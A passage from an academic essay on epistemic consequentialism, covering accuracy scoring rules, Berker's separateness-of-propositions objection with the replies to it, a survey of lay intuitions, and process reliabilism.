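The Brier score penalizes an error about one proposition by at most 1, so accurate answers to a handful of other questions can outweigh the error in any single belief. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for being certain of something false. This rules out an agent becoming certain of something she thinks might be false, but it allows her to come as close to certainty as she likes if the gain in accuracy elsewhere is large enough. Since a believer in God need not be certain, the infinite penalty does little to stop her from adopting that belief in exchange for accuracy on other questions. Both rules are strictly proper and agree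 about what she should believe when nothing else depends on it, but they differ on how much accuracy she must gain elsewhere to justify believing something else.

### Weights, closeness to the truth and additivity

Giving every proposition equal weight is implausible, for the same reason that phone numbers were a problem for veritists. As with true beliefs, the veritist can multiply each penalty by the importance of the proposition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Fixed weights leave strict propriety intact, because multiplying a penalty by a positive constant doesn't change which credence minimises it. But they change how much accuracy must be gained on other propositions to offset a loss on one. If the scientist's belief about God had a weight of 10, she would need 39 settled questions instead of 4 to justify lowering her credence to 0.01 on the Brier score.

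Ben Levinstein objects that the importance of a proposition can depend on how things turn out. A stranger's well-being will matter much more to someone if she falls in love with him than if she never meets him. Such weights conflict with strict propriety. Suppose a person thinks it 50% likely that she will fall in love, and accuracy about this matters three times as much if she does. Her expected penalty for having credence x is 0.5 × 3(1 − x)² + 0.5x², which is lowest at x = 0.75, so she would expect to do best with a credence that she regards as too high. The argument from dominance to the laws of probability also fails on such a measure, so its defenders must say that this kind of importance isn't part of epistemic value.

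Graham Oddie objects that the usual scores ignore how close a falsehood is to the truth. Suriname's flag has one star. Suppose two people wrongly rule this out. The first divides her credence equally between two stars and three, and the second is certain that there are two. Oddie thinks the second is nearer the truth, but she scores worse, because her squared penalties for the three answers add up to 2, compared with 1.5 for the first. Schoenfield (2019), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, argues that a proper measure can take account of closeness to the truth. One way is to add the proposition that there are at most two stars and give it more than twice the weight of each of the others, so that the second person scores better. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, however, argue that the history of science is full of counterexamples to the standard scoring rules, and that accuracy therefore can't be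 the only epistemic value.

Pettigrew used to argue that adding up the penalties is the natural way to measure total inaccuracy, because a person's credences are a collection of separate opinions rather than a single state. Critics answer that accuracy may depend partly on how credences relate to one another. If A and B are both true or both false, for instance, perhaps it is more accurate to be equally confident of both, as an omniscient person would be. The Brier score, which is additive, already favours this. If both are true, credences of 0.9 and 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.26, while credences of 0.7 in each have a total of only 0.18. Pettigrew once assumed that additive measures could accommodate any such feature, but he now considers this a flimsy basis for an argument, because he knows of only two features that they have been shown to capture.

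He therefore proves Joyce's conclusion without assuming additivity, using only continuity and strict propriety. He also extends the result to conditionalization, although there he still has to add a person's earlier inaccuracy to her later inaccuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now presents the dominance theorem in this stronger form.

Abandoning additivity doesn't eliminate trade-offs. A non-additive measure still gives a single number to all of a person's credences together. If it is continuous and always improves as credences move towards the truth, any gain on one proposition will outweigh a small enough loss on another, though how large a loss it can outweigh may now depend on what else she believes. To exclude trade-offs, one set of credences would have to count as better than another only if it is at least as accurate about every proposition. Most sets of credences would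 then be impossible to compare, and the dominance argument would fail for the reason given above.

### Attitudes to epistemic risk

James allowed people to differ in how they weigh truth against error when forming all-or-nothing beliefs. Thomas Kelly has suggested that such differences can also justify different credences on the same evidence. In Horowitz's version of Kelly's example, two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding error and has a credence of 0.6.

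Horowitz argues that under strictly proper scoring rules, a difference in values can't explain why two people have different credences on the same evidence. She compares the two voters in the election example with two customers at a diner, one who prefers fries and one who prefers ice cream. If the customers swapped tastes, they should swap orders. But if the voters swapped strictly proper scoring rules, their credences should stay the same, because they should conditionalize under every such rule. So if their credences differ after they get the same evidence, they must have had different credences before they got it.

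The choice of scoring rule can matter when the best credence isn't available. In a case from Sarah Moss, a scientist will change a person's credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8, and the person chooses which. The Brier score rates the two equally, since each is 0.1 away from 0.7, but the logarithmic score favours 0.6, with an expected penalty of 0.632 instead of 0.639. Horowitz replies that neither choice is fully rational and that ordinary disagreements aren't like this. But trade-offs resemble Moss's case in one respect, because the grant-seeking scientist can't have both the credence her evidence supports and the discoveries the grant would pay for. How she weighs errors of different sizes therefore affects which offers she should accept, even if it doesn't affect her credences the rest of the time.

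Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, accepts Horowitz's point about scoring rules and moves the attitude to risk into the decision rule. Someone choosing her first credences has no probabilities with which to calculate an expected score, so Pettigrew has her use a generalised version of the Hurwicz criterion. For a single proposition and the Brier score, a credence x of at least 0.5 has a penalty of (1 − x)² at best and x² at worst. If the best outcome has weight λ, she should minimise λ(1 − x)² + (1 − λ)x². The minimum is at x = λ when λ is above 0.5, and at x = 0.5 otherwise.

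A cautious person starts at 0.5, while a risk-taker with λ = 0.7 may start at 0.7 or, by symmetry, at 0.3. Suppose both see evidence that is twice as likely if the proposition is true. After conditionalizing, the cautious person has a credence of 0.67, and the risk-taker has 0.82 if she started at 0.7. Pettigrew concludes that many credences can be rational on the same evidence, and that a risk-taker may even have several to choose from.

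This preserves James's idea, but the differences it permits are rather arbitrary. With no evidence about the proposition, the bold person may be 70% confident that it is true or 70% confident that it is false, and her attitude to risk doesn't favour either. Pettigrew must also explain why this attitude governs only her initial credences, since on his view she chooses later ones by a risk-neutral rule. Horowitz doubts that any distinctively Jamesian argument will succeed for credences, and suspects that the mistake is to treat epistemic rationality as a kind of decision theory.

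### Doubts about strict propriety

These results depend on strict propriety, which not every measure of accuracy obviously must have. One argument for it starts from an example of David Lewis's. Suppose *Consumer Reports* recommends one toaster but rates a rival magazine, which recommends a different toaster, as the better guide. Nobody could follow all its advice. Likewise, it seems incoherent to have a credence of 0.7 while expecting 0.9 to be more accurate.

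Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, accept that a person should not expect other credences to be more accurate than her own, but deny that propriety follows. Lewis's example rules out only a combination of credences and a scoring rule, and a person who has both could fix the problem by changing either. Someone who is certain about everything, for instance, expects her own credences to do best even when the penalty is simple distance from the truth. The example also doesn't support the strict version of propriety, because learning that another set of credences is equally good is no reason to give up one's own.

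Joyce tries to close this gap by arguing that any probabilities could be the right credences to have, because a person might learn that they match the objective chances, and that a good measure shouldn't rate other credences as highly as the right ones. Blackwell and Drucker reply that some probabilities could never be right. For example, a person might be certain that an event has a chance of 1 and also certain that it won't happen. These credences break no law of probability, but learning the chances could never make them reasonable. The same is true of certainty that no one has any beliefs. A weaker principle that covered only reasonable credences would avoid these counterexamples, but the dominance theorems assume strict propriety for all probabilities.

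Another of Pettigrew's arguments connects accuracy with calibration, the match between credences and frequencies. If a person is well calibrated, seven in ten of the propositions to which they give a credence of 0.7 are true. Levinstein objects in *Accuracy Uncomposed* that calibration belongs to a whole set of credences, which fits badly with Pettigrew's view that such a set is only a collection of separate opinions. Levinstein also thinks an accuracy-first theory should explain why calibration is valuable instead of assuming it.

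Even if these arguments succeed, strict propriety doesn't connect accuracy with evidence. Someone convinced that the moon landings were faked, whose credences obey the laws of probability, expects those credences to be more accurate than an astronomer's, while the astronomer expects the opposite. The first person can be criticised only for her prior credences or for how she responded to evidence, and a strictly proper score gives no grounds for criticising the priors.

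Blackwell and Drucker also argue that propriety is a bad guide for people who have made mistakes. Suppose the doctor carelessly moves to 0.9 after a positive test, when she had planned to move to 0.8, and then notices the slip. Surely she may correct it. Yet calculated from her present credence, the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for staying at 0.9 and 0.10 for moving to 0.8, so by that measure she should stay at 0.9. The natural reply is that noticing the slip gives her new evidence, on which she can conditionalize. Blackwell and Drucker answer that this works only if she already had a view about what to believe on discovering that particular mistake, and that rationality doesn't require people to foresee all their mistakes.

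## Testing the theory on trade-off cases: Berker's argument and the replies to it

Once a consequentialist has a measure of accuracy, she can work out what people should believe in particular cases under her theory. Critics have looked for cases where the answer is plainly wrong. The best-known case comes from Roderick Firth, and Berker uses Richard Fumerton's version of it.

After long and careful thought, a scientist has concluded that God does not exist. A religious organisation might fund her research, but it gives grants only to believers. She is such a bad liar that its review board would see through any pretence, so she can get the money only by coming to believe in God. With the grant, she would form many new true beliefs and correct many false ones, all on matters of great intellectual significance.

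Berker expects most people to agree that if she came to believe in God on this basis, her belief would not be justified. Yet to a veritist the exchange looks excellent, since she accepts one probable error and gains many truths. Assessing the way she forms the belief, instead of the belief itself, does not obviously help. A method that leads people to believe in God in such circumstances would also bring them more truth overall, although Berker admits that he may have to make the grant more productive, or such offers more common, for this to hold.

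Other philosophers had used similar cases, but only against very crude theories. Berker draws a general thesis from this one, which he calls the separateness of propositions, after the separateness of persons. According to this thesis, when we assess a person's belief in a proposition, it is irrelevant whether the belief promotes true belief, directly or indirectly, about any other proposition. Strictly speaking, the thesis concerns propositions at a time, because it is equally irrelevant whether believing something today will help a person to be right about it next year. Berker allows no exceptions. He thinks the separateness of persons is debatable, because everyone accepts some trade-offs between people, but he sees no room for such debate in epistemology.

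Berker also denies that he is arguing by counterexample. The scientist's story has peculiar features (one might doubt that anybody can come to believe in God for the sake of a grant), and he doesn't want his argument to depend on them. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism: Haters Gonna Hate*, quotes a later paper by Berker, *The Rejection of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2013), which describes the argument as a recipe for generating counterexamples. If a consequentialist revises her theory to deal with one case, Berker can make another with the same structure. But each case the recipe produces still has to be convincing.

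### Counting only present beliefs, or only non-causal effects

The scientist's belief in God would cause the scientist to form true beliefs in the future. A consequentialist could reject this trade-off by denying that a belief's causal effects count in its favor, or that its future effects do.

On the first repair, a belief can promote epistemic value by being true or by being part of something valuable, but not by causing a true belief. Berker calls the relation of part to whole constitutive, as when reading the first page of a book is part of reading the book. The scientist's belief in God only causes her later discoveries, so those discoveries no longer count in the belief's favour. Berker asks what reason a consequentialist could have for this restriction, apart from avoiding the objection. The basic idea of consequentialism is that some things are good in themselves and others are good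 because they promote those things, and nothing in that idea excludes promoting them causally. Process reliabilists even depend on causes, since they assess beliefs by the processes that cause them.

The second repair follows Richard Foley, who describes our epistemic goal as *now* believing what is true and *now* not believing what is false. If only present beliefs have value, the discoveries that the grant would pay for don't count. Consequentialists in ethics have done something similar. To explain why a person shouldn't commit one murder to prevent other people from committing five, they count a murder as worse from the point of view of the person who commits it. This doesn't explain why she shouldn't commit one murder today to stop herself from committing five next year, so they also count a murder as worse if it is committed now.

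Berker finds this repair unmotivated as well, because it is mysterious why today's true beliefs should have value if tomorrow's have none. The repair also fits badly with deliberation, since someone who needs ten minutes to think a question through wants to have the right answer when she finishes, but on this view her goal is to be right immediately. And if causing true beliefs still counts toward justification, Berker wonders whether the scientist's belief in God would become justified once the research was done and she held all the resulting true beliefs at once.

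The restriction to the present may be less arbitrary than he suggests. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, point out that a consequentialist about practical decisions will recommend painful exercise and foul-tasting medicine for later health, but that, as far as they can tell, no existing epistemic consequentialist recommends error now for later accuracy. These philosophers instead endorse the rule of having, right now, the credences that best track the truth. Joyce and Weatherson concede that a theory with this rule may not deserve to be called consequentialism. If Joyce and Weatherson are right about what its defenders believe, the scientist's case is not an objection to the theory. But the rule still allows a person to make some of her present beliefs less accurate to make the whole set more accurate, and Berker has two further cases of that kind.

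### The paradox and the daisy

A paradox, in Berker's sense, is a set of propositions that each seem true but cannot all be true together. Suppose a student believes three equally plausible propositions, then notices that they form a paradox. A friend who knows the solution tells her that only one is false, but wants her to work out which. After a few frustrating minutes, she decides that philosophy is too hard and goes back to believing all three. Berker thinks she is clearly unjustified in believing all three and should suspend judgement until she can tell which proposition is the weakest.

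Suppose a true belief is worth +1, a false belief −w, and suspended judgement 0. Believing all three propositions scores 2 − w, so a veritist who sets w below 2 has to approve of it. Neither repair helps, because the student holds all three beliefs at the same time and their effects aren't part of the score. Making w larger doesn't help either, because Berker can use a paradox with more propositions. If there are n propositions and one is false, believing them all scores (n − 1) − w, which is positive when n exceeds w + 1, so no finite penalty for error rules out every such case.

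Some philosophers think it can be rational to hold beliefs that one knows to be inconsistent. Their usual example is an author who believes every claim in her book but says in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Berker answers that the author has only inductive evidence of an error, whereas the student can see that her three propositions conflict. He adds that anyone who defends the student must either deny that we can always gain justified beliefs by deducing them from other justified beliefs, or accept that the student can become justified in believing anything, since everything follows from a contradiction.

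However, the case is probably not about trade-offs. If exactly one of three equally plausible propositions is false, each has a probability of 2/3. Belief in any one of them, considered separately, has an expected value of 2/3 − w/3, which is positive when w is less than 2. This is the same condition as before, and the two also match for longer paradoxes. So a person who considered each proposition separately, and believed whatever was probable enough, would also end up believing all three. The problem seems to be the idea that a high enough probability is sufficient for belief, which also leads to the lottery paradox, rather than the idea that two truths can make up for an error. Credences avoid the problem. With a credence of 2/3 in each proposition, the student's total Brier penalty is 0.67, compared with 0.75 for credences of 0.5 and 1 for being certain of all three.

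Berker's other case is more effective. A man picks the petals off a daisy while reciting "she loves me, she loves me not", and comes to believe that she loves him. Whenever he forms a belief about the world, he immediately forms several beliefs about that belief, such as that he has it, that he formed it on a sunny Saturday afternoon, and that he formed it by picking petals. He then forms several beliefs about each of those, and several more about each of the beliefs that result. He is a poor judge of the world but almost never makes a mistake about his own mind. If he forms n beliefs about each belief on the level below, he gains n + n² + n³ true beliefs from picking the petals, which is 39 if n is 3 and 1,110 if n is 10.

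Picking petals can't show whether someone loves you, so his belief is unjustified. But his second belief, that he believes she loves him, is true only if he has the first. The first belief is therefore part of what makes the second true, not just a cause of it, and he has both at once. Berker adjusts what the man believes about his beliefs to extend this to every level. He also accepts a correction from Anil Gupta, who noticed that the man might gain just as many true beliefs by believing that she doesn't love him. This would matter to a theory that requires the best available option, so Berker stipulates that only the belief that she loves him triggers the others.

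Here it does matter whether we consider the propositions separately. The man has no evidence that she loves him, so only the other truths could make that belief worth having. A veritist might answer that truths about one's own beliefs are as trivial as truths about phone numbers and deserve very little weight. But even at a weight of 0.001 each, 1,110 of them outweigh one ordinary truth, and Berker can always add another level. The veritist would do better to give them no weight at all. Berker would then need an unsupported belief that is part of what makes many *important* beliefs true, and it is hard to think of one. The case is strange, but this weakens his argument less than one might expect, because the only intuition he needs is that petal-picking does not justify a belief.

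### Giving each proposition its own value

Another repair makes value relative to propositions as well as to times. A true belief about whether she loves him would then have value only relative to the proposition that she loves him.

Berker objects that making values relative helps only if it stops them from conflicting. Someone whose only goal is to have true beliefs at the present moment has no future goals to weigh against it. But she has many beliefs at that moment, so being right about one can still conflict with being right about another. Berker likens her to an ethical consequentialist who is committed to torturing one person to death to spare a vast number of people a paper cut. It would not help the consequentialist to say that she has one goal concerning torture and a separate goal concerning paper cuts, because she would still have to choose between them.

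A theory could avoid the choice by never combining the goals and assessing each belief only by whether it is true. Berker grants that such a theory escapes his argument, but it makes every true belief justified and every false one unjustified, which was Maitzen's complaint about the truth-goal.

He mentions one other veritist theory that escapes the objection, which assesses only complete systems of belief and never individual beliefs. He dismisses it because it abandons the question of what a person should believe. This seems too quick as a response to accuracy-first theories, which rank whole sets of credences. By selecting the best set, such a theory also determines what each credence in it should be. But it determines each one partly on the basis of the others, which the separateness of propositions forbids.

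Most versions of process reliabilism avoid the scientist, paradox and daisy cases because they count only the beliefs that a process immediately produces. Berker argues against process reliabilism with the example of a person who believes of every number that it is not prime.

### Whether propositions are separate in the way that persons are

The separateness of propositions takes its name, and perhaps some of its appeal, from ethics. Sharadin argues that the comparison does not support a ban on trade-offs. He points out that even philosophers who insist on the separateness of persons allow some sacrifices. Rawls's Difference Principle permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off, so it rules out a change that would enrich only the best-off. A complete ban on trade-offs between people would be absurd, because it would forbid us to give one person a mild headache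 to save five billion lives.

Sharadin concludes that Berker faces a dilemma. If propositions are separate in the way that persons are, we should expect some limits on trade-offs between them, not a complete ban. If they are separate in some other way, Berker has to explain how. He cannot just say that trade-offs between them are always wrong, because that is the claim in dispute. Sharadin adds that the comparison should be between persons and beliefs, since veritists attach value to true beliefs, not to propositions.

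This dilemma shows that the metaphor does not support Berker's thesis, but not that the thesis is false. Berker can still state it without the metaphor, as a claim about what is relevant to justification, and defend it with his cases.

Piller (2016), in *How to Overstretch the Ethics-Epistemology Analogy*, notices the same mismatch between ethics and epistemology but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Berker that no epistemic benefit makes a belief justified. It would be unreasonable to believe that illness is a punishment for sin, even if the belief led to important truths about something else. But he rejects Berker's explanation, on the grounds that people can hold us to account for how we treat them, whereas we owe nothing to propositions.

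Piller also finds two places where the comparison fails. First, we must often make a small sacrifice to prevent a large harm to someone else, as when a busy passer-by stops to help a person who has fallen, but no scientific insight, however large, would justify giving up one's belief that there is milk in the fridge. Second, it can be sensible to make sacrifices within a single life, such as paying for a new heating system to get slightly lower bills every month, but Piller can find no corresponding exchange within a single belief. If ethics forbids some trade-offs and epistemology forbids them all, the two prohibitions probably have different explanations.

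His own explanation is that to believe something is to take it to be true. The grant has no bearing on whether God exists, so it is the wrong kind of consideration to make the scientist believe that he does. A belief that leads to truths is a means to truth, but this does not make it "instrumentally true", because there is no such thing. Trade-offs do make sense for actions, however. If repeating a long number aloud to remember it prevents a person from following what a friend is telling her, she can sensibly ask which piece of knowledge is worth more.

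Piller thinks a consequentialist can accept this explanation. She can, but if a belief's benefits never justify it, she must give up the most direct way to complete the three-part recipe, which was to say that a belief is justified because of how much epistemic value it promotes. Piller replies that hardly anyone wanted to say this about individual beliefs, and he quotes Firth's remark that nobody is likely to advocate such a view. He also objects that if the scientist's case refutes only the most primitive theories, Berker needs a different account of what is wrong with the rest. Berker partly agrees. Piller quotes him as saying, in *The Rejection of Epistemic Consequentialism*, that the "central problem" is the focus on promoting value, not the neglect of separateness.

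Sharadin's other argument is directed at the cases themselves and uses an example from Mark Schroeder. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave a library and pull a book from under his shirt, which gives you a reason to believe that he stole it. If you know that Tom has an identical twin, you may feel that this reason is gone. But a third identical brother would weaken it further, so some of it must remain when there are only two. Sharadin then imagines an inept scientist whose grant would lead to only a few truths of minimal importance. He thinks belief in God would be less reasonable for her than for the original scientist. If that is right, the original scientist has at least some epistemic reason to believe, and Berker is wrong to call her discoveries irrelevant.

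It isn't clear that people would make this comparison. The inept scientist has less to gain by believing in God, but she has the same evidence about God as the other scientist, and one could reasonably judge the two beliefs equally unjustified. In Schroeder's example, each additional brother makes it less probable that the thief was Tom, so the cases plainly differ in evidence. Sharadin needs the difference between the scientists to be epistemic too, but someone who shares Berker's view will say it is merely practical.

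### A forecaster who has to consider two propositions at once

Joyce and Weatherson test the thesis on an ordinary case, with no grant on offer. Bojan, a weather forecaster, thinks that the evidence about rain next week is patchy, and that in such cases credences in a proposition and its negation need not add up to 1. His credence is 0.4 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. His colleague Ankita advises him to change both to 0.5. Whether or not it rains, one of Bojan's original credences is 0.4 away from the truth and the other is 0.6 away, so his average Brier penalty is (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26. Taking Ankita's advice would lower it to 0.25.

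This is the dominance reasoning behind Joyce's theorem. This reasoning lets a gain in accuracy on one proposition make up for a loss on another. Bojan can use Berker's thesis to resist it, since according to Berker the gain is irrelevant. This holds even though Bojan cannot tell in advance which credence will become less accurate. Similarly, in ethics, if it is wrong to harm a particular person for the greater good, it is just as wrong to harm whoever fits some description.

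Joyce and Weatherson think that Ankita's advice is sound and that Berker's general thesis is therefore false. They also suspect, but do not try to prove, that every argument for the laws of probability relies on features of a person's credences as a whole. If so, anyone who accepts Berker's thesis has no good argument against Bojan's credences.

Berker could agree that Bojan should change his credences but deny that the gain in accuracy explains why. He mentions with approval John Broome's view that rationality requires certain combinations of attitudes, whether or not they promote anything of value. A requirement that credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1 might be one such requirement. But then Berker has to treat it as basic, whereas Joyce and Weatherson can explain it.

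Berker could also limit the thesis to propositions that answer different questions. "It will rain" and "it won't rain" answer the same question, so Bojan is arguably revising a single opinion when he changes both credences. With this limit, Berker could still condemn the scientist and the man with the daisy. The limited thesis might not cover the student, whose three propositions are logically connected, but her case was doubtful anyway. This seems the better response, although it gives up the claim that gains on other propositions are always irrelevant, and Berker would need to explain when two propositions answer the same question.

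### What non-philosophers think

Berker's argument relies on the claim that no one, not even the most committed consequentialist, will accept all the trade-offs that such theories permit. In *Do non-philosophers think epistemic consequentialism is counterintuitive?*, Andow (2016) wondered whether only philosophers react this way. People feel strongly about killing one person to save five, but an unsupported belief has no innocent victim and is unlikely to provoke a visceral reaction. Without a strong sense that a trade-off is forbidden, people might judge it only by the number of truths it produces.

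Andow based his survey on a case of C. S. Jenkins's, in which a Truth Fairy offers someone many true beliefs if she accepts a proposition for which she has no evidence. In his more realistic version, a researcher called Sarah is investigating five key claims and could change the direction of her research, either by using different equipment or by making an assumption about one of the claims. In the first experiment, she will be wrong about all five claims if she changes nothing. In the second, she will be right about one if she changes nothing, and the change would risk that truth to gain the other four. Andow told participants that any false results would not be due to a mistake by Sarah. Each participant read one version and rated the statement that it is "okay" for Sarah to make the change, from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

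The first experiment had 80 participants and the second had 60 different ones, all of them adult native English speakers living in the UK.

| Experiment | Sarah's change | Claims she is right about, before and after | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different equipment | 0, then 4 | 71 | 68.5 |
| 1 | An assumption that happens to be false | 0, then 4 | 18.5 | 26.9 |
| 1 | An assumption that happens to be true | 0, then 5 | 32 | 41 |
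| 1 | An assumption with no evidence either way | 0, then 4 or 5 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| 2 | Different equipment | 1, then 4 | 84.5 | 72.4 |
| 2 | An assumption that happens to be false | 1, then 4 | 21 | 32.3 |
| 2 | An assumption with no evidence either way | 1, then 4 or 5 | 20 | 25.4 |

In both experiments, participants approved of the new equipment significantly more than of any assumption. Their approval did not differ significantly between the assumptions. Andow tentatively concludes that epistemic consequentialism is counterintuitive to ordinary people as well as to philosophers.

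Participants seem to object to assuming something without evidence, rather than to exchanges between truths in themselves. In the second experiment, most were happy for Sarah to lose one truth and gain four, as long as she did it by changing her equipment. In the first, most objected to her making a true assumption, although this would have made her right about everything without losing her any truths. This pattern fits both Berker's claim about when beliefs are justified and Piller's distinction between assessing a belief and assessing what someone does in the course of an inquiry.

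Andow suggests that the participants might be veritists who think a false belief is more than five times as bad as a true one is good. His vignettes make this unlikely. In the second experiment, Sarah scores 1 − 4w if she changes nothing and 4 − w if she makes the false assumption, where w is the weight of a false belief relative to a true one. The assumption is therefore better for any positive w. A heavy penalty for error could explain the participants' answers only if they were comparing the assumption with giving up the research.

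The survey was also small, with only about 20 people reading each version, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between answers about true and false assumptions. Andow avoided terms like "epistemically permissible", which participants might not have understood, but "okay" is vague, and some people may have been judging whether Sarah was behaving as a good researcher should. He thinks it unlikely that they were making moral judgements. The participants were also not unanimous, since the answers to some versions seemed to cluster around two points on the scale.

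Assuming something for research purposes is also different from believing it. Roberts, Andow and Schmidtke (2018), in *Lay intuitions about epistemic normativity*, ran two further experiments on guesses and hypotheses as well as beliefs. They conclude that calling ordinary people "epistemic deontologists", as the first results might tempt one to do, is too simple.

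## Evaluating processes instead of beliefs: whether reliabilism escapes the objection

Process reliabilists hold, as Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, that a belief is justified if it was formed by a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as good eyesight or careful addition. Guesswork and wishful thinking are too unreliable to justify a belief. A scientist who talks herself into believing in God to get a grant has also used an unreliable process, so her belief is unjustified however much the grant helps her discover.

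Berker (2015), in *Reply to Goldman*, states reliabilism almost exactly as Goldman did. A process takes mental states as inputs and gives beliefs as outputs. If the inputs aren't beliefs, as in vision, the process is reliable when a high enough proportion of the beliefs it produces are true. An inference starts from beliefs, and even a good inference can reach a false conclusion if its premises are false. So an inference only has to be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually leads to truths when all its premises are true. The conclusion is then justified if the premises were justified too. A shopper who adds up prices from memory has a justified belief about the total only if she adds well and her beliefs about the prices are justified.

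Reliability is the proportion of a process's answers that are right, so a process that gets 9 right out of 10 is more reliable than one that gets 800 right out of 1,000, although it produces far fewer truths.

### Rules, processes and what they bring about

Berker compares process reliabilism to a form of rule utilitarianism on which an action is right if it follows a rule that promotes pleasure well enough. Rule consequentialists judge actions only indirectly, so they can condemn the surgeon who kills one person to save five, because if surgeons were generally allowed to do this, people would avoid hospitals and more of them would probably die. Reliabilists likewise judge the scientist's belief by the process that produced it, and the process by how often it leads to truth.

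But indirectness alone doesn't protect reliabilists from the scientist's case. Suppose a hundred scientists adopt whatever belief a funder rewards. Twenty of these beliefs are true, and each grant leads to fifty discoveries. If we count every belief that results, the process produces 5,020 truths and 80 falsehoods, so it is right 98% of the time. If we count only the beliefs it produces immediately, it is right 20% of the time. Reliabilists condemn the process because they count only its immediate results, whereas a rule consequentialist in ethics would count everything that follows from a rule.

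Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn give a reason for this restriction that is unrelated to trade-offs. Suppose someone spots a book she has been looking for and learns a great deal from reading it. What she learns isn't evidence of how well she sees, because reading a book takes different abilities from finding it. Berker accepts the restriction. He says he never meant the scientist's case to be a counterexample to process reliabilism. He says the same about a similar case, in which a sick mathematician's groundless confidence that he will recover keeps him alive to finish a proof.

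Elstein and Jenkins (2020), in *The Truth Fairy and the Indirect Epistemic Consequentialist*, see promise in a form of indirect consequentialism. They discuss Crispin Wright's idea that people are entitled to accept certain propositions without evidence, such as that there is an external world. A consequentialist might try to explain this entitlement by the many truths that such acceptance makes available. But if she judges each act of acceptance this way, she must also approve of accepting a groundless proposition when the Truth Fairy offers true beliefs as a reward. An indirect test, which evaluates policies instead, could favour trusting that the external world exists over taking bribes. But this would depend on how common bribes are. In a world full of fairies who keep their word, people who accepted their offers would end up with more true beliefs, and a theory that counted all the effects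 of a policy would have to recommend taking the bribes.

### The man who thinks no number is prime

Berker offers another case as a counterexample to process reliabilism. Whenever a man considers whether a number is prime, he concludes that it is not. He is right about 25 and 604 but wrong about 7. Since primes become rarer among larger numbers, he is right more often as the range of numbers grows.

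| Numbers he considers | Primes among them | Share he gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 4 | 60% |
| 1 to 100 | 25 | 75% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 168 | 83% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 92% |

A reliabilist who thinks 92% is too low can set a higher threshold, but Berker can choose a larger range of numbers. With numbers of up to thirty digits, the man is right more than 98% of the time. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that his belief that 7 is not prime is justified, since it comes from the same process as his correct answers. Berker calls this crazy, because being right about 25 and 604 does nothing to justify the belief about 7.

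The case has the same structure as the scientist's, but it concerns a process instead of a belief. The man's process is always wrong about a few propositions and always right about a great many, and its many successes make it reliable. Berker argues that any process with this pattern would work equally well as a counterexample, and that such processes are easy to find.

When reliabilists calculate the proportion of truths, they let the man's success with 604 offset his failure with 7. The separateness of propositions forbids that, even if one doubts that his case is a trade-off because he could be right about 7 without losing anything about 604. The scientist, by contrast, has to give up a true belief to get her discoveries.

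### Accepting that the belief is justified

Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn respond that if the man really has such a process, his belief about 7 is justified. They consider three reasons for denying this. The first is that the belief is false, but most theories allow justified false beliefs, like Julia's about her birthday. The second is that the process is too simple, but the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have found many extremely simple rules of thumb that are highly reliable. The third is that the process works only because of the statistical fact that primes are rare. They reply that a person can be justified in believing that her car wasn't stolen last night just because car theft is rare in her area.

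The comparison with the car is weaker than it looks, because the owner knows that theft is rare and the man may have no idea that primes are. If he did know, he could reasonably believe that a thirty-digit number chosen at random wasn't prime. Part of what seems wrong with his actual belief is that he could give no reason for it. This is a familiar complaint about reliabilism in general, which Laurence BonJour made with the example of a clairvoyant whose power is reliable although she has no reason to think she has it. If this explains our reaction to the man, the case counts against the view that beliefs can be justified by facts the believer is unaware of, and not specifically against consequentialism.

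The reliabilist can also deny that the other truths compensate for the error. A thermometer's past readings help us decide whether to trust it today, but yesterday's correct reading doesn't make up for today's mistake. Similarly, the man's success with other numbers could matter because it shows how likely his process was to be right about this one. This seems to me the most plausible reading of reliabilism, but it makes the theory look less like consequentialism, since it treats the other truths as evidence of reliability rather than as a benefit.

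### Better processes that were available

Most people who wonder whether 7 is prime could try dividing it by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Sylvan explains in *Reliabilism without Epistemic Consequentialism* that, on Goldman's 1979 theory, a belief from a reliable process is not ultimately justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to disbelieve the proposition or suspend judgement. If the man can divide, then his belief about 7 is unjustified. So is his belief about 7,919, which is also prime, although he would have to try dividing it by 23 smaller primes to check.

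Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn reach a similar verdict about a man who believes that 7 is not prime, though he is already confident that only 1 and 7 divide 7 and that a number is prime if only 1 and itself divide it. Those two beliefs defeat the first, just as looking out of the window can defeat someone's belief from a radio report that it is raining.

Neither answer applies if the man can't divide and knows nothing about primes. His belief then counts as justified, but it is also less clear that he should have done anything differently.

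Philosophers dispute whether a consequentialist can explain why available alternatives matter. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn say that paying attention to evidence against one's beliefs helps one gain truths and avoid errors. Sylvan replies that Goldman's condition doesn't work the way a consequentialist would expect. If two rules have equally good consequences but recommend different actions, a rule consequentialist permits either action. But if one reliable process would lead a person to believe something and an equally reliable one would lead her to suspend judgement, Goldman's theory does not let her choose whichever she likes.

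### Which process is the relevant one?

To apply reliabilism, we need to know which process someone used. When a person identifies a bird at dusk, we can describe her process as using her eyes, using her eyes in poor light, identifying a bird, or identifying a small brown bird from thirty metres away. These types of process have different success rates, and we can't tell whether reliabilism counts her belief as justified until we choose one. Goldman noticed this difficulty, known as the generality problem, in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman have since argued forcefully that it is a serious objection to reliabilism.

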